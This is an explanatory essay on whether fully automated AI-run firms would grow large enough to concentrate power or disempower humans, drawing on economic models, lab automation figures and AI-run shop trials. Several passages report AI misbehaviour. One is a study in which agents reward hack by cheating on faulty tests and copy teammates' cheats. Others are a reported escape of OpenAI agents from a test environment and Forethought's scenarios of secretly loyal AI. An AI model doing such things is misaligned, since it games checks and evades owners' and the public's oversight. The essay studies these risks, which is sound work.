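# Would fully automated giant firms concentrate power and disempower humans?

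## What a fully automated firm is, and the argument about power

A fully automated firm is a company in which AI systems do all the work and all the management, though humans may still own it. No large company runs this way as of December 2026. Some writers expect such firms to emerge and think they could grow far larger than any company today. They argue that this growth would either concentrate power in a few owners or take it away from humans altogether. A reader can accept one of these claims and reject the next, so each needs separate treatment.

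The term "fully automated firm" excludes several arrangements that look similar from outside but differ in who owns the firm, who manages it and who does the work.

| Kind of company | Owner | Management | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully automated firm | Usually humans | AI | AI |
| Firm that uses much AI | Humans | Humans | Humans and AI |
| One-person firm | One human | The same human | Mostly AI |
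| AI that owns itself | The AI | AI | AI |

The one-person firm is the easiest to confuse with a fully automated firm. A founder with a thousand AI agents has no colleagues who could quit, but the founder still makes the decisions, and one person's attention still limits how much the company can take on. A fully automated firm has no such limit. If an AI owns itself, no human can collect the profits, sell the business or close it down. The argument about power instead starts from firms that humans own, at least legally.

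Real companies could also mix these forms. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional retrospective on the Effective Altruism Forum, corporations without human workers appear in 2032, mostly as gimmicks. The form that then spreads has a human board, some human employees for tasks that suit people, and effectively no humans in between. The story isn't evidence, but it makes the fair point that companies might automate their managers before their cleaners and electricians.

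### Why firms exist, and what stops them growing

Claims about how big such firms would get rely on a theory from the economist Ronald Coase's *The Nature of the Firm* (1937). Coase asked why, if markets are so good at directing work, companies exist and people take a salary and follow a boss's instructions instead of selling each hour to the highest bidder. He answered that using a market takes time and money, because buyers have to find a trading partner, bargain over terms and check that the other side delivered. Economists call these transaction costs. Inside a firm, a manager can instruct employees instead of bargaining with them over each task.

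A restaurant handles cooking inside the firm and buys plumbing from outside. The owner employs a cook because haggling over the price of each dish every evening would be maddening. When a pipe bursts, the owner calls in a plumber, because a plumber on the payroll would sit idle most of the year and the owner would have to supervise a trade they know nothing about.

Coase's theory generalises this. A firm keeps taking on tasks until organising one more internally costs as much as buying it from outside. Internal costs rise as the firm grows, because the people at the top have more to direct and make more mistakes. These rising costs limit how large even a successful firm, such as a good restaurant, can grow.

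By Coase's rule, a technology should make firms bigger only if it lowers the cost of organising work inside the firm by more than it lowers the cost of contracting it out. Cheap communication lowers both costs. A headquarters can use email to run fifty branches or to hire fifty contractors.

### Patel's picture

The best-known description of an automated firm is *What fully automated firms will look like*, a January 2025 essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. The essay assumes that AI systems can do basically anything a human can. Patel complains that, under that assumption, most people imagine everyone getting a very clever assistant and overlook what follows from the workers being digital.

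The argument starts with the fact that a firm can copy AI workers. Companies struggle to hire and train good people, but an AI worker needs training only once, after which the firm can run as many copies as it has computing power for. Since the training cost is spread over thousands of copies, it pays to make each one extraordinarily expert. If a small group has worked unusually well together, the firm can also put a thousand copies of that group on a thousand projects.

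Patel thinks copying will change management even more than labour. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees, but copies of an "AI Sundar" could replace all of Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every code change and conduct every negotiation, all following a single plan. Patel thinks this would eliminate the principal–agent problem inside the firm, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. This conclusion is too quick, because copies that agree with one another may still disagree with the company's owners. Patel concedes this when he remarks that shareholders would know roughly nothing.

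AI copies could also merge what they learn. A human chief executive sees filtered reports, but Patel's central AI manager, "mega-Sundar", would send out specialised copies and reabsorb what they learned from each customer and each engineering decision. The copies could pass this back as written summaries, as the numerical representations that models use internally, or through direct changes to the central model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but qualifies this in a footnote, saying that firms might want their AIs to keep communicating in discrete symbols because having to compress a thought is part of what makes it useful.

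Once a role costs only the computing power it uses, most roles become cheap, but a firm would spend heavily on the top one because a single strategic decision can be worth billions. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year running mega-Sundar, its AI chief executive. That would pay for millions of subjective hours of planning, including simulations of how the US competition regulator would respond if Google bought eBay.

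The last step is replicating whole firms. Patel draws on Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous essayist, who asked why outstanding corporations do not clone themselves and take over every market. Gwern answered that corporations consist of people, and nobody can copy people or the culture they carry. An investor today cannot start a hundred companies each run by an Elon Musk, but with AI firms the investor could. If the copies varied a little, the market would select among them, and firms would evolve in a way they never have.

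A firm that could replicate another company's staff internally would have little reason to pay that company's markup. Patel applies Coase's theory and concludes that firms "probably will become much larger". Each giant's main protection from the others would be its intellectual property. General Motors could clone the equivalent of Tesla's engineers, but it could not get Tesla's self-driving model or the driving data behind it without stealing them.

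Patel labels the essay as casual speculation and puts 25% on its being roughly right about how firms of such AIs would work. That figure assumes the AIs exist, so anyone who doubts that they will arrive soon has reason to give the scenario a lower probability.

### Why there might still be more than one firm

Patel also gives a reason, again from Gwern, to doubt that a single company would absorb the economy. Planners inside a company need an outside measure of how good their plans are. Machine-learning researchers would call this a loss function, a score of how badly a system is doing during training. For a company in a market, the score is profit and loss. It arrives slowly but is hard to fake, because customers can go elsewhere if the plans are bad.

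As a firm absorbs more of the economy, it has fewer outside prices to compare its own with. Suppose a conglomerate makes batteries for its own cars, and nobody else sells batteries any more. Headquarters can set whatever internal price it likes. If the battery division wastes half its budget, the cars cost more, but headquarters can't detect the waste by checking a rival's prices.

This is a good argument against a single firm but a much weaker one against twenty enormous firms, because giants competing for the same customers would still lose money when they planned badly. Patel thinks the balance may shift towards larger firms anyway as companies come to resemble software. He suggests that a giant might run an internal evolution, giving more capital and computing power to the departments that perform best. But somebody has to decide what counts as performing best, which brings back the original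 problem.

### How far firms have got by late 2026

AI laboratories have the strongest models and a strong incentive to use them. They have automated a lot of their work, but much less of their management. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), an October safety report on one of its models, finds that AI has not significantly accelerated research and development from end to end, and that humans remain involved even where AI has taken over components. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code by then. Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* reports that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. That figure counts how often a human took part, which could mean a day's work or one sentence of direction.

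OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Estimated success rates varied widely by task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI wrote that people still set its research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, all of which are management jobs.

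Other evidence points to a faster pace than Google's October findings do. In an interview covered by The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's recent progress. Scripps News's *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that an independent analysis by METR found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR cautioned in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the evidence had several plausible readings, and that Anthropic had redacted most of what METR found most informative. None of this conflicts with the 88%, because a lab can speed up a great deal while a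 person is still involved in nearly every change.

A startup called Andon Labs has been running the opposite experiment, with AI managing and humans doing the physical work. It began with a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office and moved on to shops and cafés within about a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Anthropic reported that its office shop did better in the second phase of the trial, helped by newer models, revised instructions and better tools, but running a real shop has proved harder.

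At Andon Market in San Francisco, an agent named Luna chooses the products and sets the prices, effectively as chief executive, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). In August Luna dismissed a human worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but it had forgotten the policy it wrote itself, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026).

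The Stockholm café is the better-documented case. Andon Labs gave Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, $21,000 and told it to run a profitable café. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes the first weeks. Mona arranged electricity and internet, advertised for staff and secured permits for outdoor seating. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that nothing on the menu used, and on some days it ordered bread too late for the baristas to make sandwiches. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000. Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs blamed the model's limited memory, which dropped old orders.

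Six months later the café was still losing money. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* that it recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days running the AI cost as much as the café took in, or more. One quiet café is weak evidence, since many human owners also fail to make a profit, and forgetting old orders looks like a fault that better software could fix. But Patel's firm depends on AI labour costing almost nothing relative to what it earns, which is not the case at this café.

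### The argument in four premises

Discussions of such firms often confuse two outcomes. Power concentration means a small group of humans comes to make most important decisions and other humans lose their say. Human disempowerment means humans in general, including the rich and powerful, lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes. If five people owned the five firms that produce nearly everything, and decided what those firms build and whom they pay, power would be highly concentrated, but humans would still hold it. If the five owners merely signed what their AI managers put in front of them and could not overrule it, they would be disempowered along with everyone else.

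The argument that leads from automated firms to these outcomes has four premises:

1. Fully automated firms would be very large.
2. Economic size becomes political power.
3. The checks that human workers now supply, by refusing orders, striking, resigning or reporting wrongdoing, vanish.
4. The remaining human owners lose control too.

Patel's essay argues only for the first claim. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig have built a formal model of the same question. The second claim needs a separate argument, because large companies sometimes lose to governments. The third doesn't depend on the first, because a medium-sized company with no human staff would also have no employees to leak its documents.

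If the first three premises hold, power becomes concentrated. The argument needs the fourth premise to conclude that all humans are disempowered, but that premise is in tension with the others. A few owners can rule through their firms only if their AI systems reliably do what they want. Owners lose control if the systems do not, or if events move too fast for anyone's wishes to affect them. So progress in making AI obedient would make the fourth premise less likely to hold, but could make the concentration of power worse.

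## Would automated firms grow large enough to dominate an economy?

Patel's case for giant firms is informal. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. They start from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 argument against central planning, which is that a planner needs knowledge scattered among millions of people, and no single mind can collect it. Hayek was writing about socialist planners, but a company with thousands of branches faces the same difficulty.

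### When central ownership pays

In a café chain, the manager of each café can put effort into things that no contract could spell out in advance, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. Once the money comes in, the managers bargain over it with headquarters. Managers who own their cafés have something to fall back on if the bargaining fails, so they have more reason to make the effort. But a headquarters that owns all the cafés can coordinate them, which makes everyone's effort worth more.

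One of the two barriers that have held back central ownership is that some knowledge doesn't transfer. If only the local manager knows how to run a café profitably, headquarters gains nothing from owning the ovens, which are useless to it without that knowledge. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig prove that the managers should then own the cafés, because ownership strengthens their incentives without changing those of headquarters. AI lowers this barrier by turning know-how into data. A shopkeeper used to know better than any distant executive which customer always wanted peppermint ice cream, but headquarters can learn this from a system trained on every sale in the chain.

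The other barrier is capacity. Even with all the knowledge in hand, a headquarters can think about only so many cafés at once. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig show that central ownership creates more value than local ownership if

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

Here N is the number of local managers, each with one café, and K is the number of cafés whose information headquarters can process in time to act on it. The coordination multiplier λ (lambda) measures how much more a bit of extra effort is worth when headquarters directs the cafés together. At λ = 2, it is worth twice as much. Local autonomy α (alpha), which runs from 0 to 1, is the share of the extra effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that a manager could still produce without headquarters.

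The condition comes from adding up the managers' incentives under each arrangement. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig divide the income by the Shapley value, a rule that pays each party its average contribution over every order in which the parties could join the venture. In half of those orders, a manager joins before headquarters and has only the café to work with. This is worth α/2 to a manager who owns the café and nothing to one who doesn't. Working with headquarters has a weight of (N − 1)/(2(N + 1)). Central ownership multiplies that weight by λ, but only for the K cafés that headquarters can handle. It therefore gives the larger total incentive if K × λ × the weight exceeds N × (the weight + α/2), and rearranging gives the formula.

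Suppose the chain has 100 cafés and α is 0.2.

| Cafés headquarters can process (K) | λ must exceed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 12.0 |
| 25 | 4.8 |
| 50 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.2 |

If the headquarters of a 100-café chain can follow only ten cafés, central ownership is the better arrangement only if coordination makes effort twelve times as valuable, which is hard to imagine. If headquarters can follow all 100, a gain of a little over 20% is enough. So AI could make central ownership the better arrangement by letting headquarters follow more cafés, even if coordination became no more useful.

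The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so central ownership can be worthwhile below these thresholds, for instance if headquarters' investments matter much more than the managers'. It also assumes that all managers are alike and that coordination multiplies value by the same factor whichever cafés are involved, an assumption that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig call quite strong.

### Evidence from before advanced AI

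Companies began centralising in this way decades ago. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies, an American chain, used a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough, which varieties to promote and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the company had "removed the decision-making process from the store level". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers later decided what each store stocked and how much of it.

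Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also cite figures for American retailing as a whole. The four largest firms' share rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of retail spending in 1982 and about a quarter in 2017.

All of this evidence predates advanced AI and concerns computers and data networks. It supports the direction of the prediction but gives little idea of how large AI's effect would be. Big chains also have advantages unrelated to information, such as buying in bulk and borrowing cheaply, and the retail figures can't separate those from the effect of the satellite dish.

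### What the model leaves out

Four retailers can gain market share without becoming fewer. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict more concentrated industries, but their algebra only supports the narrower claim that a typical firm would own more assets. They compare two ways of owning a given set of assets, which doesn't show how many firms would compete. Even if one chain should own 100 cafés, its number of rivals depends on how easily new chains can start up and how readily customers switch.

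The model also depends on the incentives of human managers, and a fully automated firm has no human managers. In the model, the only advantage of local ownership is that it gives managers a reason to try hard. An AI manager would presumably study the neighbourhood's tastes without owning the oven. If we remove this advantage by setting α to zero, and let headquarters process everything, any gain from coordination, however small, favours central ownership.

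So full automation seems to strengthen the case for central ownership. It doesn't equally strengthen the case for central decisions, because a headquarters could own every café and still leave the daily choices to the AI running each one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig give two reasons why it might. A trading program or military drone that has to react within milliseconds can't wait for instructions from a distant data centre. And no plan can cover everything, even among machines, so an AI on the spot may need authority to improvise. But these exceptions limit central control more than size, since a company whose drones act on their own is still one company.

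Competition law also limits size directly. Authorities can block mergers, force a company to split off parts of its business, or require it to let customers take their data to a rival. Merger control would be less useful than usual against the firm Patel describes, because a company that grows by copying its own staff doesn't have to buy other companies. Authorities would need to show that the firm had abused its market position, or get the power to break it up, and either is usually slower than blocking a merger.

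Ide and Talamàs (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, give a further reason to distinguish a firm's size from its centralisation. In their model, workers attempt problems and take the ones they can't solve to a manager. If workers can solve a share z of their problems, and each request for help takes a fraction h of the manager's time, one manager can support 1/(h(1 − z)) workers. If h is one half, a manager can support four workers who solve half their problems, or ten who solve 80% of them. Better workers make the firm bigger and less centralised, because they solve more problems without the manager's help.

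In Ide and Talamàs's model, AI's effect on firms depends on how capable it is. If it matches a typical worker from before AI, the best human workers become managers, and two-layer firms tend to get smaller and more centralised. If it matches a manager, the weakest human managers become workers, and firms get bigger and more decentralised. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, by contrast, expect size and centralisation to rise together. Ide and Talamàs's model doesn't show which would happen in fully automated firms, because no firm in it uses AI as both worker and manager. All its AI agents know the same things, so an AI manager couldn't answer an AI worker's questions.

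### Who would have the best AI

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's chapter, the economist Avi Goldfarb thinks AI could also shift power away from headquarters. A franchise manual already covers much of what a branch does, while the knowledge that is hardest to write down, about marketing and supply chains, is often held at headquarters. If AI can pass a manager's know-how to headquarters, it can also pass headquarters' know-how to a café owner, who might then not need the franchise. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this could happen, but answer that headquarters would still have the advantage where coordination matters a lot and local autonomy is low.

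Goldfarb adds that AI lets individuals do work that used to need a department. In one experiment he cites, people working alone with AI did as well on an innovation challenge as teams without it. Platforms such as Shopify already give small sellers tools for logistics and analytics while leaving business decisions to them. In an automated economy, though, the café owner would compete with a company running a million AI agents, a much stronger rival than a human team without AI. Sellers who make their own decisions also still depend on the platform's owner.

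Both points assume that small businesses can get AI about as good as the giants have. Goldfarb expects AI to spread widely because personal computers, the internet and mobile phones all did, and notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by late 2024. He expects this only if several competing models remain available and regulators allow open ones.

The models publicly available in late 2026 fit that expectation well. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) puts the best model anyone can download about three months behind the best closed ones. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a wider gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. Among closed models, Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) found Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public systems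 roughly tied. A lab in that position can't charge a monopoly price, because its customers would switch to a competitor.

However, these comparisons only cover models that the public can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026) that both companies have internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Their concern is safety, but the policy would also leave a lab's own businesses with better AI than anyone else could buy. Accounts from employees are weaker evidence than test scores, but they matter here because a firm would find it much easier to get ahead of its rivals with AI that they can't get. Even access to an equally good model doesn't put a café owner on equal terms with a large firm, since running a million copies of it takes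 a great deal of computing power.

### Whether copies need supervision

A firm could also outgrow its rivals by being cheaper to run. In Coase's theory, internal costs limit a firm's size. Much of that cost is supervision, and Patel expects copying to remove the principal–agent problem that makes supervision necessary.

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) directly tested how copies behave together. The study ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents received programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit honest code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. When agents running one OpenAI model worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents running the same model into teams with a shared record of everyone's work. When the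 record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet about a third of the agents who saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat themselves. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Agents with identical weights can behave very differently depending on what they have seen. A company of copies may be more vulnerable to temptation than a human workforce, because a temptation that works on one copy is likely to work on most of them.

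These agents may not have been pursuing interests of their own, the way an embezzling manager does. Many cited the "accepted" label as a reason to think the cheat was allowed, so they may have misjudged what their principal wanted. Either way, the owner gets bad code and has to pay for checks.

The problem may also be fixable. Claude Opus 5.5, the one Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also helped. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning and 2 after a second. When the cheat had already been accepted in the record, however, 82% cheated despite a warning. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so these rates wouldn't carry over to a whole company. They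 still show that copying an AI doesn't by itself remove the need to supervise it.

### How fast a firm would have to grow

Even a firm that is cheap to supervise and has the best AI would start from a small base. Walmart has the largest revenue of any company, about $680 billion, against world output of about $110 trillion, according to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*. That is 0.6%, which overstates Walmart's share because revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, while world output counts only the value each business adds.

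If an automated firm reached 1% of world output and then grew by 50% a year while the rest of the economy grew by 5%, it would produce half of all output after about 13 years. The ratio of its output to everyone else's would start at 1/99 and rise by a factor of 1.5/1.05, or about 1.43, each year. If the firm grew by 20% a year instead, it would need about 34 years, and at 10% it would need about 99.

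It would be hard for the firm to keep outgrowing the rest of the economy for 13 years, during which it would grow about 185-fold. It would have to sell most of its output to customers whose incomes grow by only 5% a year, or else use much of it to build more of itself. Prices would tend to fall in any market it flooded, so its share of income would grow more slowly than the quantity it produced. Land and energy could become scarce. Rivals that copied its methods would also grow faster than 5%, and a government could intervene at any point.

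A lead might also widen by itself. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the idea that AI and robots would let an economy turn output directly into more labour. That labour would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. In the essay's simple version, output at time t is Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant, so an economy twice the size has twice the growth rate. The leader would eventually produce nearly everything without conquest.

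Trade changes this, because countries that trade freely grow as one large economy. Forethought concludes that a country would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow the others. A firm producing 1% of world output would be far below that threshold, and the producers of the other 99% could trade among themselves and outgrow it.

Forethought therefore sketches a different route for a single company, which first gains a monopoly on the most advanced AI, then races to build factories and robots before its rivals catch up. The world has roughly $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that started with $1 trillion and doubled it every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. But Forethought originally estimated that physical capital would take about a year to double once AI could do everything humans do. At that rate, the company would need nearly nine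 years to reach $400 trillion, even if capital in the rest of the world didn't grow. In a later note in the essay, Forethought says faster doubling is more plausible if AI has first improved itself very rapidly. It concludes that a company could conceivably outgrow the world but probably won't, partly because governments would have strong security reasons to stop it.

Such a company might keep secrets more easily than a country could. Forethought expects a company to coordinate better and to refuse trades that give away its lead. A contributor to the LessWrong forum discussion *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* points out that a company without human staff would have no people for a foreign government to recruit as spies. If that is right, AI could spread more slowly than Goldfarb expects. But a company also reveals its technology by selling it. Rivals can take a robot apart,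 and they can train their own models on the answers of any AI they can buy. To keep its lead, the firm might have to withhold its best products, which would reduce the revenue it needs to grow.

A firm could become very large while still producing far less than half of world output. If it grew 20% a year while the rest of the world economy grew 5%, its share of world output would rise from 1% to 5% in about 12 years. Today only the American and Chinese economies have larger shares.

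## Which checks disappear when a firm needs no human workers?

80,000 Hours points out that running Amazon takes about 1.5 million people. Anyone who wants to act on that scale today has to persuade many people that the project is worth doing, or at least tolerable. Employees can refuse an order, resign or report what they have seen. People also matter in the wider economy because businesses need workers and customers with wages to spend, and in politics because governments need productive citizens to tax.

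A single fully automated firm would remove only the check that its own workers could have placed on it. People would lose their importance as earners and taxpayers only if such firms took over most paid work.

### Workers who always obey

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes what leaders could do once they no longer needed the cooperation of people who might refuse. The paper is about seizing control of a state, but part of its argument starts inside a company. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

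The simplest danger is singular loyalty, Forethought's term for AI workers built to obey one leader rather than an institution or the law. This could happen without anyone planning a coup. Suppose an AI company trains its AI engineers to follow any legal instruction. Some human engineers also want ethical limits, but management argues that these would slow the work. The company then has a workforce that will do anything legal, including things many human engineers would refuse to do.

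An AI could also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve its users while working for someone else. A chief executive with an obedient AI workforce could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which would then help build the same loyalty into its successors. Governments and armies might eventually install these models. Forethought judged in April 2025 that it would be very hard to build in a secret loyalty unnoticed, because the known methods were crude and took a lot of technical work. But if AI did that work, there might be no human developers to notice.

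Forethought's remaining concern is exclusive access, in which a few people can use far more capable AI than anyone else. Many researchers at an AI company need its best models to do their jobs. Once AI has replaced those researchers, the company could restrict the models to a handful of executives, who might demand to use them unmonitored, citing productivity or legal risk.

Heads of state and generals could abuse AI too, but the leaders of AI companies pose a special risk because they control how the systems are trained. They could make a system secretly loyal to them long before any buyer tests it. The owner of an automated supermarket chain would be in a weaker position if the chain rents its AI, because the AI would come trained to refuse some requests. The developer's chief executive may face no such limit, and could use secret loyalties to influence supermarkets that somebody else owns.

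Forethought expects pressure to make AI follow the law and ethical norms, especially in armies and governments, where scrutiny would be heaviest. It doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, but it worries that leaders have both the motive and the authority to push for such loyalty.

### What staff pressure has achieved

How much of a check automation would remove depends on how well employees restrain their leaders now. The most dramatic case is the revolt at OpenAI in November 2023, after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reversed the decision and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The threat was less risky because Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for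 everyone, according to the letter quoted in Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023).

The staff won within days, and Altman returned. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI couldn't survive an exodus on that scale. Three directors lost their seats, and the two new ones had a reputation for being friendlier to investors. During the revolt, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, posted that "OpenAI is nothing without its people". That was true in 2023, but it wouldn't be true of a fully automated company.

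It's much less clear that the revolt served the public. The board was itself a check on the chief executive, and it had dismissed Altman for not being consistently candid with it. Employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI's recent $86 billion valuation would let them sell some of their shares, according to DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023). A Fortune reporter (2023) understood that one of the company's venture capital investors had helped draft the petition.

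In sworn testimony in 2026, Murati said Altman had once told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. She said she didn't believe this was true (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

The staff may still have been right. According to their letter, reported by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), the board had said that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. An employee could oppose that without thinking about shares. But the case shows that staff can use their power to remove a restraint on a leader as well as to impose one. With an automated workforce, the outcome would have depended on whom the AI obeyed. The dismissal would have stood if the AI answered to the board, but the board might have struggled to dismiss anyone if the AI was loyal to the chief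 executive.

The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), had a more obviously public purpose. In it, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They feared that AI research done by AI could outpace people's ability to understand or control the results. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

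This letter is a poor test of whether workers can restrain their bosses, though, because many of the bosses signed it, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, notes that the signatories didn't ask any company to slow down yet. The letter also contains no threat to resign.

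Employees have also taken positions that could lose their companies business. Nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI urged their employers to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on its use of their AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept an arrangement that Anthropic had rejected because it would not let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

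Staff pressure doesn't reliably serve the public. In 2023 it was very strong, but the employees had a financial interest in their demands and an open job offer. Workers with no such offer, or with goals that would reduce the value of their shares, would find it harder to act together.

Employees are perhaps more dependable as witnesses than as strikers, since a strike needs hundreds of people but one engineer can reveal a hidden loyalty. Employees can also share what they know after they leave. Fortune reported that when OpenAI tried to end its nonprofit parent's control, former employees described the company's original commitments in a court brief. A company that had never employed anyone would have no former employees to do this.

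### Why it matters to be needed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask what would happen if this dependence on people disappeared throughout society. They distinguish two ways people influence economies and states. Explicit influence is deliberate, as when people vote, strike, or choose what to buy. Implicit influence comes from being needed. For example, a government that wants a productive workforce has a reason to build schools even if nobody campaigns for them.

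In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. These shares overlap, since one measures what people earn and the other what they spend. Kulveit and colleagues use them to show that the economy consists mostly of people producing things for other people. A café serves the coffee its customers like because they have money, which most of them earn by working. If AI did all the work, the 60% that now goes to workers would by default go to the owners of AI and other capital, and businesses would have less reason to care what everyone else wanted.

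Households could still receive money from shares, pensions or the state. If every citizen owned shares in the automated firms, a country might have plenty of consumers with money to spend and no workers. So the economic check depends on who owns the firms as well as who works in them. If a few people own them, most others will depend on what those owners or the government choose to pass on.

Kulveit and colleagues expect owners who keep people closely involved in running their companies to lose out to competitors. Suppose two shipping companies use equally good AI to set prices and routes. One lets the AI sign contracts immediately, while the other requires a person to read and approve each one. The second company has to pay its reviewers, and it loses business while they read. As AI gets faster and its work more complex, the reviewers fall further behind or start approving contracts they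 don't understand.

This argument is strongest where mistakes do little damage. If one bad contract can sink a ship or bankrupt the company, careful review may save more than it costs, and insurers may insist on it. Governments can also require every company to keep the same level of oversight, which removes the advantage of cutting it. The signatories of the July letter described a similar problem from inside the AI industry, where each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked governments to help because a common arrangement could reduce the disadvantage of being cautious.

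Kulveit and colleagues apply the same reasoning to states. Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, run offices and fight wars, which has encouraged them to provide education and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Taxes on automated firms could replace taxes on citizens, and automated security forces could replace the police and soldiers.

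The closest existing comparison is the rentier state, a country that lives largely off income such as oil revenue. Its rulers depend less on taxpayers and can use the money to buy the loyalty of the army and other powerful groups. But oil income alone doesn't make a country undemocratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one. Pensioners in most rich countries also have political influence despite doing little paid work, because politicians want their votes.

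These examples suggest that people can keep explicit influence after they stop being useful as workers, at least for some groups and where institutions are already strong. They are only a partial guide to full automation, because Norway still needs workers and soldiers, and pensioners live among people the state needs.

Kulveit and colleagues also see a problem with redistribution. If a government taxes automated firms and pays everyone an income, it replaces lost wages but becomes the source of nearly everyone's livelihood. The state could then pressure citizens by withholding their income, and they could no longer withhold their labor in response. A legal right to the income, or shares that people own outright, would reduce the state's leverage but would still depend on courts that the government obeys.

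### From wealth to political power

Losing these checks makes people easier to ignore, but it doesn't by itself put a firm's owners in charge. Hadshar, who also wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, describes three ways that owners or others could take charge.

One risk is a power grab, in which a small group uses AI to take over an institution, most obviously by controlling enough military robots to stage a coup. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the rest of the army didn't intervene, so the group wouldn't need to replace every soldier with a robot.

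Companies could also gain power more slowly, through wealth. If a few AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, its government would have strong reasons to please them, even without bribery. A company might even become rich enough to bypass governments, although the conditions for outgrowing the world economy are hard to meet.

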